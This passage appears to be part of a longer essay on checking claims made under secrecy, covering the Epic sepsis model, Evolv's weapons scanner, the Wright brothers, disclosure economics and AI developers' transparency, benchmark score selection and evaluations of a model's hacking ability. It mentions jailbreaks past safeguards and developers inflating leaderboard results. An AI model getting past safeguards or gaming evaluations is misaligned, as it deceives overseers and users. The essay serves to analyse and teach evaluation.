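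| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only about one alert in eight would concern a patient with sepsis. Doctors had also recognized many of the real cases themselves. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases in the study, the model flagged only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics promptly.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap between the two AUC figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and left out scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's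 analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

Timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics, the score jumps at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 4:00. The model would be credited with almost two hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that limited the model to data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. Its accuracy was then no better than chance.

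### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said their threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

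The first objection does not explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. The point about the 183 patients is fairer, since each of them might have benefited from earlier treatment. But the model raised alerts in nearly 7,000 hospital stays, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183.

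Epic also denied that the model was secret. According to Fierce Healthcare, it said that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and inputs, and that a customer website gave accuracy figures and information about training. In effect, customers could inspect the model in confidence. The Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents" that might not match results in practice. A hospital that read those documents would have found an accuracy figure based on Epic's definition of sepsis, and would have needed its own data to test the model under a different one.

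Few customers seem to have looked that closely. For *Accountability, Secrecy, and Innovation in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Software*, Rai, Sharma and Silcox interviewed developers and health care institutions. They found that developers guarded their training data and model details, but that neither the FDA nor the institutions buying the software were asking for those details. It was also unclear whether the FDA and the buyers always asked for rigorous evidence of performance. By the time of the Michigan study, about three years after the release of Epic's model, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it.

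### The revised model

Epic released a new version in 2022. The company had started work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees, used a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients.

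In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The hospitals used it for their alerts while the original ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. To compare alerts, they set thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

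| Result across the four health systems | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time its claim held up. The advantage also largely remained, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics or related tests.

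The original model's results suggest that Epic's first claim was too general rather than baseless, since its AUC reached 0.84 at one site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other studies found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Across nine hospitals, the original model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A cancer center therefore could not have predicted how well the model would perform from a single accuracy figure provided by the vendor.

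Performance still varies between sites. To catch 60% of cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that developed within the next 12 hours. The model also cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases from the accuracy figures, depending on the site.

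The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives. Its accuracy figures could also be somewhat too high, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large overestimate unlikely.

An editorial published with the 2021 study had warned that hospitals might find more complex models impossible to validate for themselves. The researchers were able to test the decision trees the same way as the simpler formula, by comparing scores with charts. However, this first large independent test appeared more than three years after the new version was released. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the original.

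### A federal label for hospital algorithms

US rules recently began requiring vendors to give hospitals some of this information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies electronic record software. Certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. A final rule from ONC (2024) revised the certification criteria for software that helps clinicians make decisions. Since January 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool as part of certified software have had to show users 31 "source attributes". These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it, how well it performs and its known limits. Most of these attributes reveal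 little about how to build the tool. Developers must also manage the risks of such tools.

ONC is withdrawing the requirements. In December 2025, it proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropping the source attributes, which it called "model cards". The final rule of October 2026 removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the model cards and the risk-management duty (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The old requirements remain in force until the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

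Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. Most public commenters opposed the removal, and some replied that the cards were meant for the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

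Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large academic hospital probably will, but a small one with no data scientists may not know what to ask for. The loss also matters to hospitals that can run their own tests, because they need a stated figure to compare their results with. Without Epic's stated accuracy figure, the Michigan researchers could not have shown that its model performed worse than claimed.

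### Evolv's claim to find weapons

Evolv's Express scanner consists of two posts that people walk between without stopping or emptying their pockets. It senses metal with low-frequency electromagnetic fields and uses software to identify objects that are likely to be weapons. Evolv advertised that Express could ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, work more accurately than a metal detector and cut staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, said its systems "have the signatures for all the weapons that are out there", as quoted in the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*.

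A weapons scanner involves the same trade-off as a sepsis alarm. Setting it to react to almost any metal will stop students with laptops, while making it less sensitive will let some knives through. Evolv's claim was attractive because the company promised to avoid this trade-off.

### One test, two reports

In 2021, NCS4, a center for sports security at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at Lower.com Field, a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The following year it published a 25-page report that gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. A private version ran to 52 pages and, unlike the public one, specified what the scanner had missed, according to 10TV, a Columbus television station.

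The private report showed that Express had missed 42% of the knives. It had detected most handguns but missed one very small model on two walk-throughs, and its results for some metal pipes were mixed. According to the BBC, the 42% figure was for large knives in 24 walk-throughs, which would be ten misses. The test was too small to measure the true miss rate precisely, and if each walk-through was an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22% to 63%. The result is still strong evidence against a claim to detect all weapons, because a scanner that missed only 5% of knives would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing ten out of 24.

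An average score can hide a failure like this. Suppose evaluators rate a scanner out of 3 on each of 25 criteria, such as ease of setup and speed of entry, and it gets 3 on all of them except knife detection, where it gets 1. Its average would be 2.92, even though a school worried about stabbings would care most about knife detection.

The university center released the private report by mistake in response to a public records request from IPVM, a research company that covers the security industry, according to WCNC Charlotte. IPVM and the BBC published the results in the fall of 2022. The request was possible only because the center belonged to a state university, since a private testing company would not normally have had to answer one.

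IPVM later examined more than 1,000 pages of documents about the evaluation. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that Evolv paid for the testing, that neither Evolv nor the center disclosed this, and that the center let Evolv set evaluation criteria and heavily edit the public report. Evolv had presented the evaluation as independent. It said it had not chosen the evaluators and described their backgrounds, which included a career in the US Secret Service and security work for professional sports.

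Both accounts can be true. Independent evaluators may have recorded the missed knives accurately, as the private report suggests, while Evolv influenced what the public read about them. A buyer judging an evaluation therefore needs to know who controlled the final text as well as who ran the test. The same question arises at AI laboratories, as with the evaluator METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

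### Security as a reason for secrecy

Evolv cited security, rather than competition, as its reason for withholding the full report. Evolv's *NCS4 Full Report Request* describes the contents as "sensitive security information" and offers them, under a non-disclosure agreement, to qualified security professionals directly responsible for deploying Express. The argument is that an attacker could use the results to choose a weapon that the scanner tends to miss.

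This is a better argument for secrecy than a company's fear of losing sales, because ignoring it would hurt the people walking through the scanner. A list of the handguns and pipes that got through would help someone plan an attack. Publishing even an overall miss rate could do some harm, since a scanner may deter people who believe it works.

But the argument supports withholding much less than Evolv withheld. The center could have published the miss rate for knives as a group without naming the knives or describing how the testers carried them. Schools would have learned that they needed another way to find knives, and attackers only that a knife might get through. Deterrence is also a weak reason to mislead buyers, because a school that trusts the scanner may drop other precautions. In Utica, New York, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student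 at school.

Under the non-disclosure agreement, a school's security director who obtained the full report could decide against the scanner but could not show parents or a neighboring district why. Cochrane's reviewers had turned down a similar offer from Roche for much the same reason.

### The Federal Trade Commission's case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued Evolv in November 2024, about two years after the private test results came out. Its complaint accused the company of making what *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) calls "false and unsubstantiated claims" about the scanner's effectiveness. The allegation that claims were unsubstantiated matters when a company keeps its evidence private, because an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC also alleged that Express detected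 only metal, so calling it a weapons detector instead of a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction" (complaint, quoted by EFF).

According to the FTC, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 so that Express would detect more knives. Evolv warned customers that the scanner would still miss some knives and raise more false alarms, and that schools might need extra staff. It also advised them to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC said these changes made the system more like a traditional, cheaper metal detector.

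Evolv agreed to settle on the day the FTC filed its complaint. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It also barred the company from misrepresenting how well its products detect weapons, ignore harmless items or compare with metal detectors. The same law against deceptive business practices covers AI developers' claims.

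### What customers could see

A hospital learns about the sepsis model's mistakes whether or not an alarm sounds, because staff keep treating the patient and updating the chart. A school using the weapons scanner can count alarms and see which were false, but nobody searches the students it lets through, so a missed knife goes unnoticed unless someone finds or uses it.

A police trial in the New York subway in 2024 also left the scanner's sensitivity unknown, because the police did not know how many knives had passed undetected. Officers scanned people 2,749 times at 20 stations and recorded 118 false alarms and 12 knives, according to ArcaMax. These figures give a false-alarm rate of about 4% and suggest that roughly one alarm in eleven was for a real knife.

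Rather than relying only on the published report, a school district could have run its own output test by asking for a trial scanner and having staff carry knives through it. Twenty-four walk-throughs would take an afternoon. But the district would have needed a reason to doubt a university's score of 2.84 out of 3, and someone who knew that the average might hide a weak result on knives.

A customer that has good records may also keep them to itself. In 2026, Medicare ran a pilot in which AI vendors helped decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. According to Nonalgorithmic, the public saw these records only because EFF sued to get them. The Michigan researchers, by contrast, worked at a university that encourages publication, and their study reached every other hospital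 using Epic's model.

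## The Wright brothers, whose secret claim was true

Orville and Wilbur Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, used secrecy to hide a good result, whereas Theranos, Volkswagen and Evolv used it to hide bad ones. The brothers made the first controlled, powered airplane flights in North Carolina in December 1903 and spent the next two years improving their machine near Dayton. According to East Carolina University, they avoided reporters and photographers there because they feared that someone might discover how they controlled the airplane.

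According to an early account held by the Lilienthal Museum, the brothers made 49 flights in 1905, seven of which damaged the machine. The last, on October 5, covered about 24 miles in 30 laps and ended when the fuel ran out. Spectators had begun to gather by then, so the brothers stopped flying and eventually took the machine apart. They did not fly again until May 1908.

The Wrights had good reason to be cautious, because they had no patent yet and anyone standing near the field could see the pilot twist the wings to keep the machine level. Every flight exposed part of their method, whereas Theranos could hide its chemistry inside a case. They wanted to sell the machine to a government, and until they had a signed contract they let no buyer see a flight or the airplane, as Science 2.0 recounts. Wright (1906) reports in *Wilbur and Orville Wright, by Orville Wright, to Frank S. Lahm* that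 they had just given a French group an option on the first machine, after offering to sell to the French government for 1,000,000 francs (roughly $190,000).

### Fliers or liars

The public first learned the details when a Paris automobile paper printed a letter the brothers had sent to a French army captain. On January 13, 1906, Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* listed reasons to doubt the letter. It argued that American reporters would surely have found out about such flights near a large town, and that Samuel Langley, a much better-known experimenter, had never managed to launch a machine with a person aboard. It also questioned why two Americans would offer their invention to France first. The brothers would neither substantiate the figures nor fly in public, so the magazine asserted "the right to exact further information" before believing them.

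French newspapers called the Wrights *bluffeurs*. In February the Paris edition of the New York Herald wrote that they were "in fact either fliers or liars", as quoted by Parks (2011), in *Fliers or liars?*

In March the brothers sent the Aero Club of America a statement naming 17 people who had seen them fly. To check their claim, Scientific American sent each witness eleven questions and received eleven replies. *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), which the magazine published on April 7, treated the flights as real and explained that the brothers were withholding photographs and data because they had no patent. In December the magazine ran an editorial titled *Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane*.

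These findings, which the magazine published less than four weeks after the brothers' statement, revealed nothing about the design. The inquiry was imperfect because the Wrights had chosen the 17 witnesses and six did not answer. Still, a hoax would have required many people to lie to a national magazine. European doubts lasted much longer. Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans, France, on August 8, 1908, almost three years after the 24-mile flight, and a French writer who was there conceded that Europe had accused the brothers of bluffing for far too long.

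### The Army's terms

The Wrights wanted a contract before they would fly for a buyer, and buyers wanted to see a flight before they would pay. The US Army got around this by signing a contract that paid nothing until the machine had passed its trials. It invited bids in December 1907 with *Signal Corps Specification No. 486*, and it signed with the Wrights the following February. The machine had to:

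- carry two people weighing about 350 pounds together, with enough fuel for 125 miles;
- stay in the air for at least an hour, steer easily in every direction, and land at its starting point fit to fly again immediately;
- reach 40 miles per hour in still air to earn the full price, which was $25,000.

The Army tied payment to measured speed. It would pay 90% of the price at 39 miles per hour and 50% at 36, and it would reject anything slower. It would add 10% for each full mile per hour above 40, up to 44. The winning bidder had to post a bond equal to the full price and pay for the trials, so an inventor who bid with a machine that could not fly risked losing money. The terms were demanding even for the Wrights, who had not yet carried a passenger when the Army issued them.

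Orville began the trials at Fort Myer, Virginia, in September 1908. On September 17 a propeller cracked in flight and the machine crashed, badly injuring Orville and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The Army postponed the remaining trials to let the brothers try again. *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909* (Bradsher, 2019) reports that Orville flew with a passenger for 1 hour, 12 minutes and 40 seconds on July 27, 1909.

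The speed trial followed on July 30. Orville flew five miles to a hill near Alexandria at 37.735 miles per hour and returned at 47.431. The Army averaged the two speeds to get 42.583 miles per hour and paid $30,000. A steady wind slows an airplane in one direction by as much as it speeds it up in the other, so the average is the speed in still air. The difference between the two legs suggests a wind of almost 5 miles per hour. Timing only the return leg would have raised the price to the maximum of $35,000, and timing only the outward leg would have lowered it to $17,500.

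The Army could measure the airplane's speed without understanding how it worked. It learned something about the design beforehand because bidders had to submit scale drawings, the machine's weight and wing area, and a description of the engine. It promised not to show the plans to other bidders and reserved the right to inspect the manufacturing. But the price depended on the flights, regardless of what officers thought of the drawings. Once the Army owned the machine, its engineers could examine every part, but this mattered less to the Wrights by then because they had their patent.

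The trials showed that the airplane could do what the Wrights had promised, but not that it would do so reliably or safely. The contract allowed three attempts at the speed test and three at the endurance test, and required only one success in each. A machine that could reach the required speed on only a third of its attempts would have had about a 70% chance of passing the speed test. The contract also set no limit on how often the machine could crash.

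### Keely's motor

John Keely, a Philadelphia inventor, had shown how little a demonstration proves when the inventor controls it. From 1872 he claimed he could use what he called "etheric" force to extract a powerful vapor from water and air. Investors, including John Jacob Astor IV, put large sums into his work. Visitors to his workshop watched machines run, but when stockholders asked for a motor they could sell, he said he needed to do more experiments. After he died in 1898, investigators searched the building and found a large metal sphere and tubing beneath the floor, which could have supplied compressed air. Critics disputed his claims throughout, but he kept his company going for about a quarter of a century.

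Keely's visitors could see that something was turning a machine, but not what was powering it. They had not chosen the place, the equipment or the measurement. The Wrights also had some control over their trials. They put off the speed flight for two days because of the weather and chose a small, light officer as the passenger. But the Army had set the pass mark in advance and laid out the course, and its officers timed the flights with stopwatches.

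### When silence is bad news

The skeptics of 1906 treated the Wrights' refusal to fly in public as a sign that they were bluffing. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic result on when such an inference is justified. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who can conceal any fact he has about a product's quality but cannot misstate it. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, he ends up disclosing everything that matters.

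Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates why with student grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 show them to employers. An employer will then expect a student who shows nothing to have about 2.9, the average of everyone below 3.8, so every student above 2.9 is better off disclosing. Once they all do, the expected grade of the remaining students falls to 2.45, which gives those above 2.45 a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the very worst students have nothing to gain from disclosure.

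In practice, companies with good products often keep quiet, and one explanation is that proof can be expensive. In a 1983 model, Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, c, which can represent the harm to a firm when competitors learn something valuable. Suppose a product's quality can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. A firm that proves its quality receives that quality minus c, while a silent firm receives the average quality of all silent firms.

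Let t be the quality at which a firm is indifferent between the two. Firms below t stay silent, and because their qualities are spread evenly between 0 and t, their average quality is t/2. A firm at t does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

| Cost of proof (c) | Firms that stay silent | Average quality of silent firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 0.05 | Those below 0.1 | 0.05 |
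| 0.2 | Those below 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 or more | All of them | 0.5 |

When proof costs 0.05, the silent firms are all close to the bottom. When it costs 0.2, they include some that are nearly average. At 0.5 or above, no firm offers proof, so a buyer learns nothing from a firm's silence.

How much a firm loses by proving a claim depends on what the proof would reveal. Publishing a design may give competitors years of work, while publishing an error rate may give them almost nothing. Refusing a test that would reveal little is therefore much stronger evidence against a claim than keeping the design secret. Theranos looks bad by this standard, because a comparison on split blood samples would have revealed none of its secrets.

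The Wrights look much better. In 1905 a public flight could have let competitors copy their control system, so their refusal was only weak evidence of a bluff. They could name witnesses at little risk, and did so within a few months of the first doubts in print. They flew openly once they had patents and contracts. Their behavior fits the model well, although a single case cannot confirm it.

### Where the model fails

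Theranos's investors would have been suspicious if they had reasoned like Milgrom's buyer. But they invested, and the model's assumptions help explain how that could happen.

Milgrom assumes that sellers may withhold facts but cannot lie, either because buyers can verify what they are told or because the law punishes false claims. If neither condition holds, a seller can lie instead of staying silent. Theranos made false statements about its machines, and its investors mostly did not verify them.

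The buyer must also treat missing evidence as a reason for doubt. Theranos's investors seem to have treated it as neutral, or even as a sign of a valuable secret. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with a similar scene, in which investors considering a new share offering see an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of the firm's technology. Someone watching a good demonstration can easily forget to ask what the presenters left out.

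In another version of Milgrom's 1981 model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. The buyer should then assume that every unreported fact is no more favorable than the least favorable reported one. Suppose a company has tested a device on 50 tasks and publishes its results on five, the lowest of which is 90% accuracy. The buyer can infer only that the other 45 results are probably no higher than 90%, so it would be too generous to assume that they are around 90%.

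Buyers also need to know how much proving a claim would harm the seller. A firm with a bad product has a strong reason to exaggerate this harm, as Theranos arguably did when it described its altered machines as a trade secret. A buyer can ask exactly what a competitor would learn from the test. If the seller cannot name anything, the test would probably do little harm.

Some firms also have no evidence to disclose, which prevents full disclosure even when proof is free. The economist Ronald Dye analyzed this possibility in 1985. Suppose half of all firms have never tested their products and cannot prove that they haven't. If quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, firms that have tested and scored below about 0.41 will stay silent, because buyers cannot tell them apart from the untested ones. The average quality of silent firms is also about 0.41, not far below the overall average of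 0.5. A buyer can remove this excuse by requiring a test, since a firm that must run one can no longer claim to have no results.

Verrecchia (2001) acknowledges in *Essays on Disclosure* that the assumption of a fixed cost is also open to criticism. An excellent invention may be more worth copying than a mediocre one. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which very good news can provoke a competitor or some other party to act against the firm. In some outcomes, firms disclose only middling results and withhold both the best and the worst. Wagenhofer's model might describe the Wrights in 1905 better than the basic model, because a machine that could barely leave the ground would not have been worth stealing.

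In these models, a firm that does not yet know its own quality would often prefer to commit to silence, because proof costs money and doesn't raise the price it can expect on average. If a company decided before running any tests to publish nothing, buyers can therefore infer little about its results from its silence. They can infer more if it stops publishing just after the results come in.

### The claims nobody remembers

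People remember exposed frauds and forget most of the true claims, which makes secrecy look worse than these models imply it should. A customer whose machine works as promised does not usually sue the maker, and reporters seldom write about a secret process that works as its owner says. People remember the Wrights' true claim because of what they invented.

We therefore cannot work out from exposed frauds what share of secret claims were true. Suppose historians know of 50 exposed frauds among 1,000 companies that made secret claims. If investigators caught every fraud, 5% of the claims were false, but if they caught only one in ten, 500 were false, or half. Keely's fraud could easily have gone uncounted if nobody had searched his workshop after his death.

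To estimate the share, researchers would have to list the claims before anyone knew which were true, and then check all of them. Ioannidis and colleagues began with a suitable list of health start-ups, but they counted publications instead of testing products. An open trial like the Army's comes closer, because every bidder faces the same test whether or not anyone suspects fraud. But the results would probably make secretive inventors look more honest than they are, because those who know their machines don't work have good reason not to bid.

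## What AI developers withhold and what outsiders can test

Anyone who pays for access to an AI model can give it a hard task without knowing how its developer trained it, just as the US Army could time the Wrights' airplane without knowing how it flew. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also report their own tests in a system card published with most major releases. But each developer largely decides what goes into its system card, and outsiders can repeat only some of the tests.

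### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether a company has made a particular kind of information public. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest with 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta finished in the middle.

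The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information such as a model's size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Most companies published test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions and answers can score well without being able to solve similar new problems.

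The fall from 58 to 40 partly reflects changes to the index. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time, made several of them harder to satisfy, and added four companies, two of which came last. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, so the researchers compiled reports for six companies themselves, including Anthropic. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 edition is still the latest, and Wan and colleagues republished it as a journal article in 2026.

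IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and still sell AI to businesses. But IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, so its rivals probably have less to gain from the details. The index also gives points for disclosing information, whether or not it is accurate.

### Which claims outsiders can check

How well outsiders can check a developer's claim depends mainly on what the claim is about.

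| Claim | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| A model proved a theorem | The proof |
| A released model can do a task | Ordinary paid access |
| A restricted model can do a task | The developer's permission |
| A safeguard prevents misuse | Access to attack it, which can disprove the claim but not confirm it |
| The training data left out certain material | The developer's records |
| An unreleased model is safe, or staff use it in a certain way | Inspection inside the company |

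A mathematical result is the easiest to check. If a model's developer says that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. Checking a long proof takes experts or proof-checking software, but no knowledge of the model that found it. The proof does not show how many failed attempts came before it or how much people helped, so a developer can still exaggerate how good its model is at mathematics.

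Claims about safety measures are much harder to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical "jailbreak", a way past the safeguards. An outsider who found one would disprove the claim that the safeguards hold, but a hundred failed attempts would not show that the next would fail. Outsiders have even less evidence with which to check a developer's claims about how it monitors its staff's use of AI or how much AI speeds up its research.

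### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and called it a "leap" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Because of this ability, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. Most skeptics therefore couldn't test the model, and some suspected Anthropic of exaggerating.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did have access. It gave the model "capture-the-flag" tasks, which involve breaking into a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take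 a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

In June, the research organization Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen tests into one index. The tests mostly measured the ability to exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The review was not fully independent because some of the scores came from the developers, but the institute's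 own tests also showed a clear improvement.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 major organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws in their software than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. To separate the model's skill from the effect of the spending, someone would have to give old and new models the same code and budget.

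Anthropic's claim therefore held up well on exploiting flaws but remained unsettled on finding them. Reaching this point took about two months, much less than in most of the earlier cases, and did not require Anthropic to reveal how it had trained the model.

### Choosing the best score

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates each model's rating from these votes. Developers advertise high ratings, and journalists and investors follow the ratings.

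*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that a few large companies had tested many versions of a model privately and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores can inflate a rating even if every version is equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and chance variation in the votes gives each copy's rating a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points above the model's true rating. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the inflation is about 4 points.

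The dispute that followed centered on the size of this variation. A technical rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argued that the paper's simulation produced a 100-point gain only because of the variation it assumed, and that identical submissions would differ very little even after 50 tries. Arena also denied favoring large companies, and said that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked if the site had room. Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticized, which they acknowledged.

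The rebuttal is fair about identical copies, but companies usually test versions that differ. A company that picks the version voters like best may get a better model or just one whose style appeals to voters. The version of Llama 4 that reached second place was an "experimental" one tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

Companies can also train on data from the site. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

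Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows developers to test several private versions of a model. But a developer that wants an early place in the ranking must now confirm in writing that the version it tested is the one it will release. Arena also treats the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. These new votes remove the benefit of a lucky score but don't correct for tuning a model to voters' tastes.

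### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI had created the benchmark with dozens of mathematicians. It disclosed OpenAI's financial support only around the time of the announcement, and in January 2025 it confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this.

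Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role sooner and that it should have pushed harder to be open. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set as a check.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and measured a score of about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have allowed more computing time for each problem, and Epoch AI used an updated set of problems. Outsiders could not tell which of these explanations applied because they had neither the December model nor its training data.

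The secrecy about who paid for the test also resembled Evolv's. An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by keeping its questions from the developer, though developers may resist paying for a test they cannot see.

### People posing as AI

The start-up Nate said its app used AI to complete purchases at online stores. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. According to the indictment, Nate's automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors, many of them at a call center in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand. The news site The Information had reported in 2022 that the company relied heavily on human labor.

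A customer who bought shoes through Nate's app would have learned very little about how it worked, because the shoes arrived whether software or a call center handled the order. Theranos had hidden its reliance on other companies' analyzers in much the same way. But an investor could have run a better output test, for example by placing several hundred orders in the same minute. Software could have handled them at once, but a call center would probably have fallen behind. An investor could also have asked to watch one order pass through Nate's system.

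The developer of a popular chatbot could not easily use Nate's method, because people could not write long answers to millions of users within seconds. A developer could more easily use hidden human help in a staged demonstration, or in a research result it announces without showing how the work was done.

### Why a good test result can mislead

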